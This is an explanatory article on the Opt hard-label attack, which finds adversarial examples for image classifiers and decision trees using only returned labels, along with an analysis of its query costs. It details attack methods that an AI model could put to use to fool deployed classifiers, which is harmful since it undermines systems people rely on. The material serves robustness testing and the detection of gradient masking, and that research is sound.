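# The Opt attack: finding adversarial examples from labels alone, and what it costs in queries

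## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

The Opt attack finds adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from inputs it gets right. It sends inputs to the classifier and uses only the labels it returns to find a small change to the original input that causes an error. Cheng, Le and colleagues introduced the attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (July 2018). An attack of this kind shows what an outsider could do to a deployed system. It is also useful to people who have the whole model, because attacks that rely on a model's internals sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

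Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classifiers. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than the original one. A targeted attack succeeds only when it returns a particular label chosen in advance. For a photograph of a tiger cat, "bus" would count as success in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack might require "dalmatian". Targeted attacks are harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) moved away from a starting image along directions derived from images outside the target class. They reached a randomly chosen target class 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.5% of the time on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

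Distortion measures how much an altered input x differs from the original x0, with every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distortion is the square root of the summed squared differences, and the L∞ distortion is the largest single difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 0.01 gives an L∞ distortion of 0.01 and an L2 distortion of about 0.55. Changing one number by 0.55 gives the same L2 distortion but an L∞ distortion 55 times as large, so a distortion figure means little without its norm. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. The Opt attack mainly uses L2, and "distortion" from here on means L2 distortion unless another norm is named.

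### What the attacker can see

With full, or white-box, access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, the rates at which some function of the output changes as each pixel changes. With score access, the attacker can only send inputs and receive a number for each class, such as a probability. With hard-label access, the attacker receives only the top predicted class. A query is one input sent and one reply received, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker may use to attack one input. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), groups score and hard-label access under "query access" in its taxonomy of attacks, although the two require very different attack designs.

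Photo-tagging apps are an everyday example of a hard-label classifier. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, pointed to Google Photos, which labeled a user's pictures without giving any scores. An outsider could see that the app had labeled a picture "dog", but not how close it had come to labeling it "wolf". (Their "label-only" setting also includes ranked lists of several labels; a hard label is a list with one entry.) Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, thought most deployed systems returned only a final label, and named face identification, self-driving cars and voice assistants. They call attacks that need only this label *decision-based*.

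*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls label-only access the most limited form of black-box access "and hence the most practical". An attack that assumes little access is more practical in that it applies to more systems, but it also tends to need many more queries, and an operator can make it impractical by charging for queries or capping them.

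### The Carlini-Wagner loss, and what labels do to it

An attacker would like to minimise the distance between x and x0 subject to the label being wrong. Carlini and Wagner found that condition too irregular for standard optimisers to handle, so they replaced it with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the input gets closer to fooling the model. They compared seven candidates. The best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the examples they produced, and the worst was cross-entropy, the one that earlier work had most often suggested. One of the best compares raw scores. The 2019 conference version of the Opt paper, by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), gives its untargeted form as

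L(x) = max{ Z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x), −κ }

and the attacker minimises

distance(x, x0) + w · L(x).

Here y is the original label and Z_i(x) is the model's score for class i before it is converted to a probability. The loss is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The weight w (Carlini and Wagner write c) sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and κ sets how far the other class's score must exceed the original's. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the two scores are equal.

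Suppose a toy classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and takes an input of two pixels, a and b. The score for cat is 2 − 2a − b, the score for dog is 2a + b − 1, and x0 is (0.20, 0.30). An attacker who sees only labels can still fill in the loss formula by putting 1 for the class the model returned and 0 for the other. With κ = 0, the two versions of the loss are as follows.

| Input (a, b) | Cat score | Dog score | Loss from scores | Label | Loss from labels |
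|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.30) | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.60 | cat | 1 |
| (0.21, 0.30) | 1.28 | −0.28 | 1.56 | cat | 1 |
| (0.20, 0.31) | 1.29 | −0.29 | 1.58 | cat | 1 |
| (0.52, 0.45) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | cat | 1 |
| (0.53, 0.46) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | dog | 0 |

With scores, the attacker can work out which way to move from two small trial steps. Raising a by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.04 and raising b by the same amount lowers it by 0.02, so the attack should raise both pixels, and a twice as fast as b. With only labels, both trial steps leave the loss at exactly 1. The decision boundary, where the label changes from cat to dog, is 0.36 from x0 at its nearest point, so no shorter step from x0 changes the loss. Even at (0.52, 0.45), where dog trails by only 0.02, the loss is still 1.

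The difference is nonzero only when the two points straddle the boundary. The loss then drops by 1, and dividing by a step of 0.01 gives a slope of −100. Halving the step doubles the slope, so its size reflects the attacker's choice of step, not any steepness in the model. Cheng and colleagues plot the same sudden drop for a small three-layer neural network. They note that minimising such a function directly is a combinatorial search, which is hard in the thousands of dimensions of an image.

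### Optimising from function values alone

The trial steps in the toy example are the basic move of zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function F using only its values, not its derivatives. To estimate how F changes along a direction u, the attacker evaluates it at x and at x + βu for some small β, and divides the difference by β. Repeating this for every number in the input estimates the full gradient, but a typical ImageNet input has 299 × 299 × 3 numbers, and at two evaluations each, Ilyas and colleagues count 536,406 queries for a single gradient. A method that needs fewer queries draws a modest number of random directions, multiplies each by the difference measured along it, and averages the results. The average is noisy but points roughly in the direction in which F increases, so the attacker steps the opposite way. Both methods work on a model that returns scores. On the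 label version of the loss, every difference is almost always zero, so the average gives no direction. An attacker who sees only labels must either do without derivative estimates or use the labels to build another function whose value does vary.

### Two earlier attacks

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses no derivatives. It reverses the usual order by starting from an input that already gets a label the attacker wants, however far that input is from x0, and moving towards x0 while keeping such a label. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the classifier gives it a label other than the original. A targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier already puts in the target class.

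At each iteration, the algorithm first moves sideways in a random direction on a sphere around x0, so that the distance to x0 stays the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards x0 and queries again. It keeps the new point if the label is still wrong and otherwise returns to the old one. The algorithm adjusts both step lengths as it proceeds. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step, about half of all sideways moves should keep the wrong label, so the algorithm shortens them if the share is much lower. It also shortens the inward step when too many attempts fail, and the walk has converged when the length of that step approaches zero.

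The results were good for such a simple method. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier at the time, the median squared change per input dimension was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had full access but used default settings, and 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool, another full-access attack. The method's weakness is that it needs a great many queries, because each label is used only to accept or reject one random proposal, and the next proposal is just as random. Cheng and colleagues add that the attack is not guaranteed to converge.

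The attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which the Opt paper calls Limited Attack, builds a function that varies with small changes to the image. It makes copies of the current image, adds a little random noise to each, and queries the classifier for their labels. If only the top label is visible, the image's score is in effect the share of copies that the classifier puts in the target class. For example, in one dimension with noise spread evenly over ±0.001, an image 0.0004 inside the target region keeps the target label in 70% of its copies, and one 0.0006 inside keeps it in 80%. The share behaves like a probability, so the attacker can estimate its gradient from random directions, as with real scores.

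This substitute takes many queries. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies per score and 50 points per gradient, or 2,500 labels for one step. Even with 50 copies, the measured share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the true share is 70%, which is not much less than the difference between the two images in the example. The share is also informative only near the boundary, because deep inside either region all the copies get the same label and small changes to the image don't change the share. The rest of the algorithm helps to keep the image where the share varies. The attack is targeted and limits L∞ distortion. It starts with an image of the target class, clips it into a wide box around x0, and then alternates between two steps. It shrinks the box as far as it can without losing the target label, then moves the image so that the share rises again.

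### The Opt attack and its uses

The July 2018 preprint was by Minhao Cheng, Thong Le, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh of the University of California, Davis, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Jinfeng Yi of JD AI Research. It described Boundary Attack as the only existing approach. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 added Limited Attack as a second. Cheng and colleagues also build a function out of labels, but theirs measures the distance from x0 to the boundary in a given direction. They search for the direction in which that distance is smallest. Many more label-only attacks have appeared since. A 2026 survey by Yuan and colleagues classes Opt and its successor Sign-OPT as attacks that optimise a direction, separate from those that estimate the boundary locally and those that exploit its geometry.

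Label-only attacks can be useful even to someone who owns the model and can compute exact gradients, because some models mask their gradients, making them zero or misleading although adversarial examples lie close by. The standard example is defensive distillation, a defence from 2016. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, and removes the division when the network is used. The scores that enter the final layer grow by a factor of T, the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner restored it to 100% with attacks that included the score-based loss above, and Brendel and colleagues broke the defence without using scores at all. On handwritten digits, Boundary Attack needed a median squared change of 4.2 × 10⁻³ against the distilled network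 and 3.6 × 10⁻³ against an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of about one and a half in L2 distortion, so distillation may have helped a little there, but far less than the gradient attacks had suggested.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends running at least one attack that uses no gradients and at least one that uses only hard labels. An attack with full access to the model has more information, so it should nearly always do better than these. If it does worse, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Score-based attacks allow the same comparison, but a model that rounds or thresholds its scores can defeat them by accident. A defence is much less likely to accidentally block an attack that uses only labels.

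Recent papers still report gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, and avoids them by modifying the loss. A tester has to find the fault before choosing such a remedy, whereas a label-only attack works without that step. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an image-compression defence that withstands attacks using gradients computed through the defence itself but fails against black-box attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a score-based attack to check for masking, and finds it in one kind of model out of the many tested.

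A failed label-only attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Any attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distortion that would work, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that models with random elements defeated the gradient-free attacks then available. But for some models, a tester has no gradient to use instead. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, change their output in jumps. Cheng and colleagues included them among their targets because gradient-based attacks don't work on them even with full access.

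## Turning labels into a distance to minimise

Cheng and colleagues minimise the distance from x0 to the boundary along a straight line. Turning the line slightly usually changes that distance slightly, so the attacker can learn which directions are better by trying small turns.

### The boundary distance g(θ)

The search direction θ is a vector with d entries, one for each number in the input. Write f(x) for the label the classifier returns for x, and y for the original label. For an untargeted attack, the boundary distance is

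g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x0 + λ θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y }

and for a targeted attack with target label t it is

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x0 + λ θ/‖θ‖) = t }.

Dividing θ by its length ‖θ‖ leaves a vector of length 1, so λ is the L2 distance from x0. The attack minimises g(θ) over θ. If θ* is the best direction, the adversarial example is

x* = x0 + g(θ*) θ*/‖θ*‖.

Any altered input x lies on the ray from x0 in the direction x − x0, at distance ‖x − x0‖. The smallest value of g over all directions is therefore the smallest distortion that fools the classifier, which is the same minimum a search over inputs would find.

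The two-pixel classifier from the previous section returns "cat" as long as 2a + b is below 1.5, and x0 is (0.20, 0.30). Raising a alone reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.400. Raising both pixels equally, in the direction (1, 1), reaches it at 0.377. The shortest distance is 0.358, in the direction (2, 1). Suppose the attacker starts with the direction (1, 1) and tries two small changes to it. The direction (1.1, 1) gives 0.372 and (1, 1.1) gives 0.384, so the attacker learns that a should rise faster than b, which could not be learned from the label version of the Carlini-Wagner loss.

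Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) define g(θ) more carefully in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*. They replace the minimum with an infimum, the greatest lower bound, and set g(θ) = +∞ when the ray never meets a suitable label. The infimum is needed because the two highest scores are equal exactly on the boundary, and the classifier may still return the original label there. In that case, no smallest λ gives a wrong label, so an attack has to return a point slightly past g(θ).

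Infinite values are common. The limits on pixel values are enough to cause them. In the toy example, raising only b would reach the boundary at b = 1.10, but no pixel can exceed 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore include the input's lower and upper limits in the definition.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance r from x0. Let φ be the angle between θ and the shortest way out. A step of length λ along θ brings the input closer to the boundary by λ cos φ, so the input arrives when λ cos φ = r, and

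g = r / cos φ.

If φ is 90° or more, the ray runs parallel to the boundary or away from it, and g is infinite. For smaller angles, the derivative of g with respect to φ is r sin φ / cos² φ. When θ has length 1, this is also the size of the gradient of g with respect to θ, because a small sideways move of θ turns it by an angle equal to the length of the move.

| Angle φ | g, in multiples of r | Size of gradient, in multiples of r |
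|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 32.7 |
| 89° | 57.3 | 3,283 |

The function changes slowly near its minimum, so a direction that is 25° off increases the distance by only 10%. Near 90° it is extremely steep, which matters because almost every random direction in high dimensions is near 90°.

To see why, we can take a random direction of length 1 and use the shortest way out as one of the d coordinate axes. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, which Ma and colleagues prove as a lemma. The coordinate along the shortest way out is cos φ, so its typical size is 1/√d, and a ray that reaches the boundary typically travels about √d times r. That is about 55 times the shortest distance for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, and about 518 times for an ImageNet input of 299 × 299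 × 3 numbers. Half of all directions have a negative cosine and never reach the boundary.

The distance to the boundary varies widely between random directions. In high dimensions, cos φ is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d. Of the CIFAR-10 directions that reach the boundary, about a third do so within 55r, but half do so only beyond 82r. Drawing more directions and keeping the best one reduces the distance slowly. The best of 100 still has a distance of about 22r, and the best of a million about 11r.

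Combining directions works much better than choosing among them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the shortest distance to the decision boundary within a random subspace, meaning all the combinations of m random vectors. For linear classifiers, it is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance in any direction. With m = 100 and d = 3,072, the distance along the best combination is therefore about 5.5 times the shortest, compared with 22 times along the best single vector. An attack that estimates derivatives gains this advantage because it combines information from many directions.

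The theorem is much less precise for a single direction than for a large subspace. With two classes and m = 1, it can bound the distance between 0.31 and 33 times √d · r with a probability of at least 70%. It also treats θ and −θ as one direction and uses the shorter of the two distances, so it doesn't cover the half of all rays that point away from the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, and extends the analysis to boundaries that are nearly flat locally.

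This carries over to real networks only if their boundaries are very flat. A random ray travels about √d · r, mostly sideways, before it reaches a flat boundary. If the boundary instead curves away from x0 like a sphere of radius R, it has receded by about d·r²/(2R) at that point. This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than d·r/2, or about 1,500r for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries requires a radius at least ten times larger than that.

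They tested the √(d/m) rule on four image networks of the time, averaging over 1,000 images per network. In subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the input's dimensions, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of two classes met. For CIFAR-10, a hundredth of the dimensions is still about 31, so the factor of 55 for a single direction is an extrapolation from these measurements.

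Random search did badly in practice. As a baseline, Cheng and colleagues drew 300,000 random directions per image on CIFAR-10 and found an adversarial example within a distortion of 0.15, roughly the Opt attack's average, for only 10% of images. On ImageNet, they drew 480,000 directions per image and found none within 3.11. Those networks were from the 2010s, but the gap between early directions and good ones is also large on newer architectures. When Ma and colleagues ran Sign-OPT, which minimises the same g, against a vision transformer, the mean distortion fell from 51.1 after 1,000 queries to 4.6 after 10,000.

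### The length of θ doesn't matter

The definition divides θ by its length, so g(cθ) = g(θ) for every positive c. Moving along θ itself changes nothing, and the derivative of g in that direction is zero:

∇g(θ) · θ = 0.

The gradient is therefore always perpendicular to θ. A gradient step turns θ and, by Pythagoras, also makes it longer. The gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to θ's length, since ∇g(cθ) = ∇g(θ)/c. If an attack never rescales θ, the same step size turns θ less and less. Ma and colleagues rescale θ to length 1 after each update. An implementation of the pseudocode in the Opt paper also needs this rescaling, because the last line returns x0 + g(θ)θ, which is the adversarial example only if θ has length 1.

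The same property rules out convexity. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its values, and many optimisation theorems depend on this. Suppose g were finite and convex on an open cone of directions, and take any two directions v and w in the cone. For any t between 0 and 1, the sum v + w is a weighted average of v/(1 − t) and w/t, with weights 1 − t and t. Rescaling doesn't change g, so convexity would give

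g(v + w) ≤ (1 − t) g(v) + t g(w).

Letting t approach 1 gives g(v + w) ≤ g(w). Let u be any other direction in the cone. Because the cone is open, it also contains u − sw for some small positive s. Since u is the sum of u − sw and sw, g(u) ≤ g(sw) = g(w). Swapping u and w gives the opposite inequality, so g can be convex on an open cone only if it is constant there.

For the toy classifier, g is not convex. The directions (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0) have g = 0.358 and g = 0.400, which average 0.379. If g were convex, its value at their midpoint, (0.6, 0.05), would be at most that average, but it is 0.385.

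*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search over directions. It proves that the gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is smooth and convex, which it can't be unless it is constant. The theorem may still explain why momentum is worth trying, but only experiments can show that momentum saves queries.

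In their own guarantee, Cheng and colleagues assume that the gradient of g changes at a limited rate, rather than that g is convex, and conclude that the gradient becomes small on average after enough iterations. On a flat boundary, no single limit covers every direction, since the gradient grows without bound near 90°. The gradient stays bounded over directions at least as good as the starting one, provided that θ doesn't become too short. Doubling θ halves the gradient without improving the direction, so a small gradient indicates progress only if the length of θ is fixed.

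Non-convexity needn't trap the attack. With one flat boundary, g rises steadily as θ turns away from the shortest way out, and going downhill leads to the best direction from any start with a finite distance. Traps appear when there are several boundaries. Suppose that the boundary with one class is at distance 1 and the boundary with another is at distance 1.2, at right angles to the first. In the plane of the two shortest ways out, a ray at angle φ from the first has

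g = min(1/cos φ, 1.2/sin φ).

The two values are equal at about 50°. An attack that starts at 60° descends to the second boundary and stops at 1.2, where the gradient is zero but the distortion is 20% larger than necessary. An image classifier may have many neighbouring classes, and the starting direction affects which one the attack reaches.

### Where g has a gradient, and where it jumps

For a classifier with smooth scores, Ma and colleagues work out the gradient of g exactly. Let h(θ, λ) be the original class's score minus the highest other score, at distance λ along θ. It is positive near x0 and zero at the boundary. If turning θ raises h at the old boundary point, the input has to go further for h to reach zero again, and how much further depends on how fast h falls along the ray. This gives

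∇g(θ) = −∇_θ h(θ, λ) / (∂h/∂λ), with λ = g(θ).

An attacker with only labels can't compute the right-hand side, but one with a substitute model can compute it for that model. For θ of length 1, the size of the gradient is g tan ψ, where ψ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they meet. On a flat boundary ψ equals φ, and the formula reduces to the earlier r sin φ / cos² φ. On any smooth boundary, the gradient is zero exactly when the ray is perpendicular to the boundary.

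The result requires h to be continuously differentiable, g(θ) to be finite and ∂h/∂λ to be nonzero where the ray crosses the boundary. The last condition holds for almost every individual direction, but it fails wherever a ray only grazes the boundary. This happens even with quite ordinary shapes, although Ma and colleagues regard the condition as one that generally holds unless somebody constructs a function to violate it.

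Take a disc-shaped adversarial region of radius 1 whose centre is at distance 5 from x0, and let φ now be the angle between the ray and the line to the centre. The ray enters the disc at

g = 5 cos φ − √(1 − 25 sin² φ).

| Angle φ | g | Increase in g per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5° | 4.08 | 0.03 |
| 10° | 4.43 | 0.14 |
| 11° | 4.61 | 0.26 |
| 11.5° | 4.82 | 1.06 |
| 11.54° | 4.90 | no limit |
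| 12° | ray misses the disc | |

The slope grows without limit as the ray approaches the edge of the disc. Once the ray misses the disc, g jumps to the distance of another adversarial region behind it, or to infinity if there is none.

Cheng and colleagues claim in the Opt paper that g is "usually continuous", and support this with three two-dimensional examples: a circle, a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. In the first example, the label changes on a circle of radius 0.63. If x0 is inside the circle, every ray crosses it once and is never tangent to it, so g is continuous. If x0 is outside the circle, the adversarial region is a disc, and g jumps as the ray moves past the disc's edge. Continuity therefore depends on where x0 is as well as on the classifier. Ma and colleagues make the safer claim that g is *locally* continuous, and their gradient result supports it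 wherever the ray crosses a smooth boundary without being tangent to it.

The jump in the disc example causes less trouble than it could, because it occurs where g is at its highest finite value and every downhill step turns the ray away from the edge. The risk is greatest early on, when the attack may start from a direction close to the edge. A small trial turn can then make the ray miss the disc, so that the measured difference is enormous or infinite. Ma and colleagues cap the size of the estimated gradient because finite differences can make it very large.

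Another advantage of untargeted attacks is that any wrong label will do, so a ray that misses one region may soon meet another. Where the nearest class changes, g often has only a kink, meaning that it stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Fawzi and colleagues saw such places in their slices, at points where two boundaries meet.

### Targeted attacks and decision trees

The region of a single target class may look more like a ball than a half-space. In two dimensions, a disc of radius 1 at distance 5 covers 23° of 360°, about 6% of all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with the same proportions covers less than one direction in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Random directions are clearly a poor way to look for a target class, even though real classes aren't balls. Targeted attacks therefore usually start with the direction from x0 to a real image of the target class, which gives a finite g as long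 as the classifier labels that image correctly.

Even then, turning the direction can make it miss the target class in one model but not in another. Ma and colleagues describe a case where the direction still reaches the target class in the model under attack but misses it in a substitute model, making the boundary distance there infinite. They then choose a different target class in the substitute.

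A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold, so its regions are boxes with flat sides. The distance to a flat side varies smoothly with the direction of the ray, which is why the Opt attack can work on trees. Cheng and colleagues plot a continuous g for their boosted trees, but g is not continuous for every tree. Their statement that g remains continuous even if the classifier function doesn't is therefore too broad.

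Suppose a tree over two pixels, a and b, returns the wrong label when a is at least 0.6 and b is at most 0.5, and x0 is again (0.20, 0.30). Raising a alone reaches the region at distance 0.40. As the ray tilts towards higher b, g increases to 0.447 at a tilt of about 27°, where the ray hits the corner at (0.6, 0.5). If the ray tilts any further, it passes above the region and g becomes infinite. Just before the jump, g rises by only 0.004 per degree. In the disc example the slope grows steeply near the edge, but here an attacker can't tell from the slope that the edge is close.

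The best direction can also point at a corner. If the tree's wrong region were a ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0.5 instead, its nearest point would be the corner, at distance 0.447. Turning the ray away from the corner would increase g by 0.016 per degree on one side and 0.004 on the other. The gradient never approaches zero near this minimum, so its size is a poor signal for when to stop. Cheng and colleagues state a weaker result for functions with kinks but no jumps, in which the number of iterations grows with d² instead of d, but no such result covers functions with jumps.

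### Limiting the largest pixel change

Many robustness tests limit the L∞ distortion, so that no pixel may change by more than some amount ε. The attack could minimise this distortion by dividing θ by its largest entry, ‖θ‖∞, instead of by its L2 length, which would make λ the L∞ distortion. Cheng and colleagues rejected this because the maximum makes g harder to optimise in practice.

They don't elaborate, but the flat boundary suggests why. The maximum depends only on the largest entry of θ, and which entry is largest can switch abruptly. This switching is worst at the minimum the attack is searching for. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the most effective change moves every pixel that affects the score by the full ε, up or down, whichever helps. The corresponding entries of the best direction are therefore equal in size and tie for the maximum. Increasing any one of them raises the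 maximum, while decreasing it leaves the maximum unchanged, so the function has a kink in each of those coordinates at its minimum.

The 2019 version of the Opt paper adds a smoother objective, which the July 2018 preprint did not have:

g(θ) = min over λ of Σᵢ ( max{ λ|θᵢ|/‖θ‖∞ − ε, 0 } )²,

subject to f(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖∞) ≠ y, or = t for a targeted attack. The quantity λ|θᵢ|/‖θ‖∞ is simply the change to pixel i. The objective takes the amount by which each pixel exceeds the limit, squares it and adds up the results. Every pixel over the limit contributes, and because of the square, its contribution fades out smoothly as it comes back within the limit. The largest entry gets no special treatment, since the division by ‖θ‖∞ only sets the scale of λ.

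In the toy example with ε = 0.3, the three directions compare as follows.

| Direction | Change to (a, b) at the boundary | L2 distortion | L∞ distortion | Smoothed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.400, 0) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.0100 |
| (2, 1) | (0.320, 0.160) | 0.358 | 0.320 | 0.0004 |
| (1, 1) | (0.267, 0.267) | 0.377 | 0.267 | 0 |

The best direction under L2, (2, 1), breaks the limit, but (1, 1) meets it. The attack has succeeded once the objective reaches zero, and because the gradient is then zero too, the search doesn't continue towards smaller distortions. The method tests whether it can find an adversarial example within ε, so looking for the smallest L∞ distortion requires repeating the attack with lower limits.

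Later attacks use the equal entries instead of smoothing them away. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a family of methods that consider only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, because successful L∞ perturbations often change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. These methods flip signs and keep a flip only if it shortens the boundary distance, so they need no derivative. The best known of them, RayS, handles only untargeted attacks, as Xu and colleagues point out.

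## Measuring the distance with label queries

The attacker can bracket the value of g(θ) with two labels. If the classifier returns the original label at distance 1.00 along θ and a wrong one at 1.03, the label changes somewhere in between, and further queries inside that interval narrow it. Cheng and colleagues use a slow search along directions the attacker knows nothing about, and a fast one along directions close to one the attacker has already measured. Both searches also work for targeted attacks, where the attacker looks for the target label instead of any wrong label.

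### A new direction

With θ scaled to length 1, the slow search moves outward from x0 in steps of length α, querying x0 + αθ, x0 + 2αθ and so on until the label is wrong. If that happens at step i, the boundary lies between (i − 1)α and iα. A binary search then repeatedly queries the midpoint of this bracket. If the midpoint has the original label, it becomes the new near end; otherwise, it becomes the new far end. The search stops once the bracket is no wider than the tolerance τ.

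Suppose the boundary is at 1.023 and τ is 0.0001. With α = 0.1, the outward stage takes 11 queries and the binary search 10, or 21 in all. With α = 0.01, the stages take 103 and 7. Small steps are expensive, but large ones can miss an adversarial region altogether. (Cheng and colleagues called the outward stage "fine-grained" in July 2018 and "coarse-grained" in 2019, but it is the same procedure.)

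The outward stage never ends if g(θ) is infinite. If θ points from x0 to an image that the classifier puts in another class, the search need go no farther than that image. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which the attacker finds such an image, or random noise with a wrong label, and skips the outward stage by running a binary search along the line to it. If the line crosses several boundaries, the search may settle on a farther one.

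The code released with the Opt paper, *batch_attack.py*, measures the distance differently. It starts at distance 1 and multiplies the distance by 1.05 until the label is wrong. It then queries 99 evenly spaced points between x0 and that point, takes the nearest one with a wrong label, and runs a binary search in the interval just before it. The growth stage finds a wrong label quickly, and the grid checks for a nearer one. The code sends all 99 grid points but counts only those that return the original label. If the boundary is at 0.2 and every point beyond it has a wrong label, the code counts 19 queries for the grid, while an operator who charges by the query would bill for all 99.

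### A direction close to the last one

Most of the attack's measurements are along directions that differ only slightly from one with a known distance v, so the fast search, Algorithm 1 in the Opt paper, starts at v. If the label there is still the original one, the search moves the far end of the bracket outward by 1% at a time until the label is wrong. Otherwise, it moves the near end inward by 1% at a time until the original label returns. A binary search then narrows the bracket to find the new distance.

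The following search has v = 1, a true distance of 1.023 and τ = 0.0001.

| Query | Distance tested | Label | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00000 | original | |
| 2 | 1.01000 | original | |
| 3 | 1.02010 | original | |
| 4 | 1.03030 | wrong | 1.00000 to 1.03030 |
| 5 | 1.01515 | original | 1.01515 to 1.03030 |
| 6 | 1.02273 | original | 1.02273 to 1.03030 |
| 7 | 1.02651 | wrong | 1.02273 to 1.02651 |
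| 8 | 1.02462 | wrong | 1.02273 to 1.02462 |
| 9 | 1.02367 | wrong | 1.02273 to 1.02367 |
| 10 | 1.02320 | wrong | 1.02273 to 1.02320 |
| 11 | 1.02296 | original | 1.02296 to 1.02320 |
| 12 | 1.02308 | wrong | 1.02296 to 1.02308 |
| 13 | 1.02302 | wrong | 1.02296 to 1.02302 |

Four queries bracket the boundary and nine halvings locate it. The algorithm returns the far end, 1.02302, because the classifier gets that point wrong. The measured distance is therefore never too short, and it is too long by at most τ. (Even so, an error of that size can swamp a derivative estimate, which depends on small differences between distances.)

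The printed algorithm wastes two of these queries. Query 3 shows that the label at 1.0201 is still the original one, but the algorithm leaves the near end of the bracket at 1. Moving it to 1.0201 would leave a bracket 0.0102 wide, which needs seven halvings instead of nine. The released code has the same inefficiency.

The 1% steps suit small changes in distance. The search needs 10 widening steps if the boundary has moved outward by 10%, and 70 if the distance has doubled.

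### The cost of one measurement

Let W be the width of the bracket when the binary search begins. Each query halves it, so after n queries the width is W/2ⁿ. The search stops when this is at most τ, which takes log₂(W/τ) queries, rounded up. If the fast search has widened the bracket k times, the total cost of one distance evaluation is

c = 1 + k + ⌈log₂(W/τ)⌉.

Halving τ adds one query, and making it ten times smaller adds three or four. In the example, c changes as follows.

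| Tolerance τ | Halvings | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.00001 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 15 | 19 |

The Opt paper gives no value for τ, but the released code uses 0.00001. Because that tolerance is fixed while the widening steps are percentages, c also depends on the distance. When one widening step is enough, c is 18 at a distance of 50 and 10 at a distance of 0.15, so measurements take fewer queries as the distance shrinks. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) give the number as "tens of queries" in *Sign-OPT*. The code's counter is too low here too, because it leaves out the query that ends the widening, so it would report 15 queries for a search that sent 16.

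No other search can locate the boundary to the same precision with fewer queries in the worst case. From each label, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary a point is on, so n labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ positions. The attacker can save queries only by starting with a narrower bracket or by doing without the exact distance.

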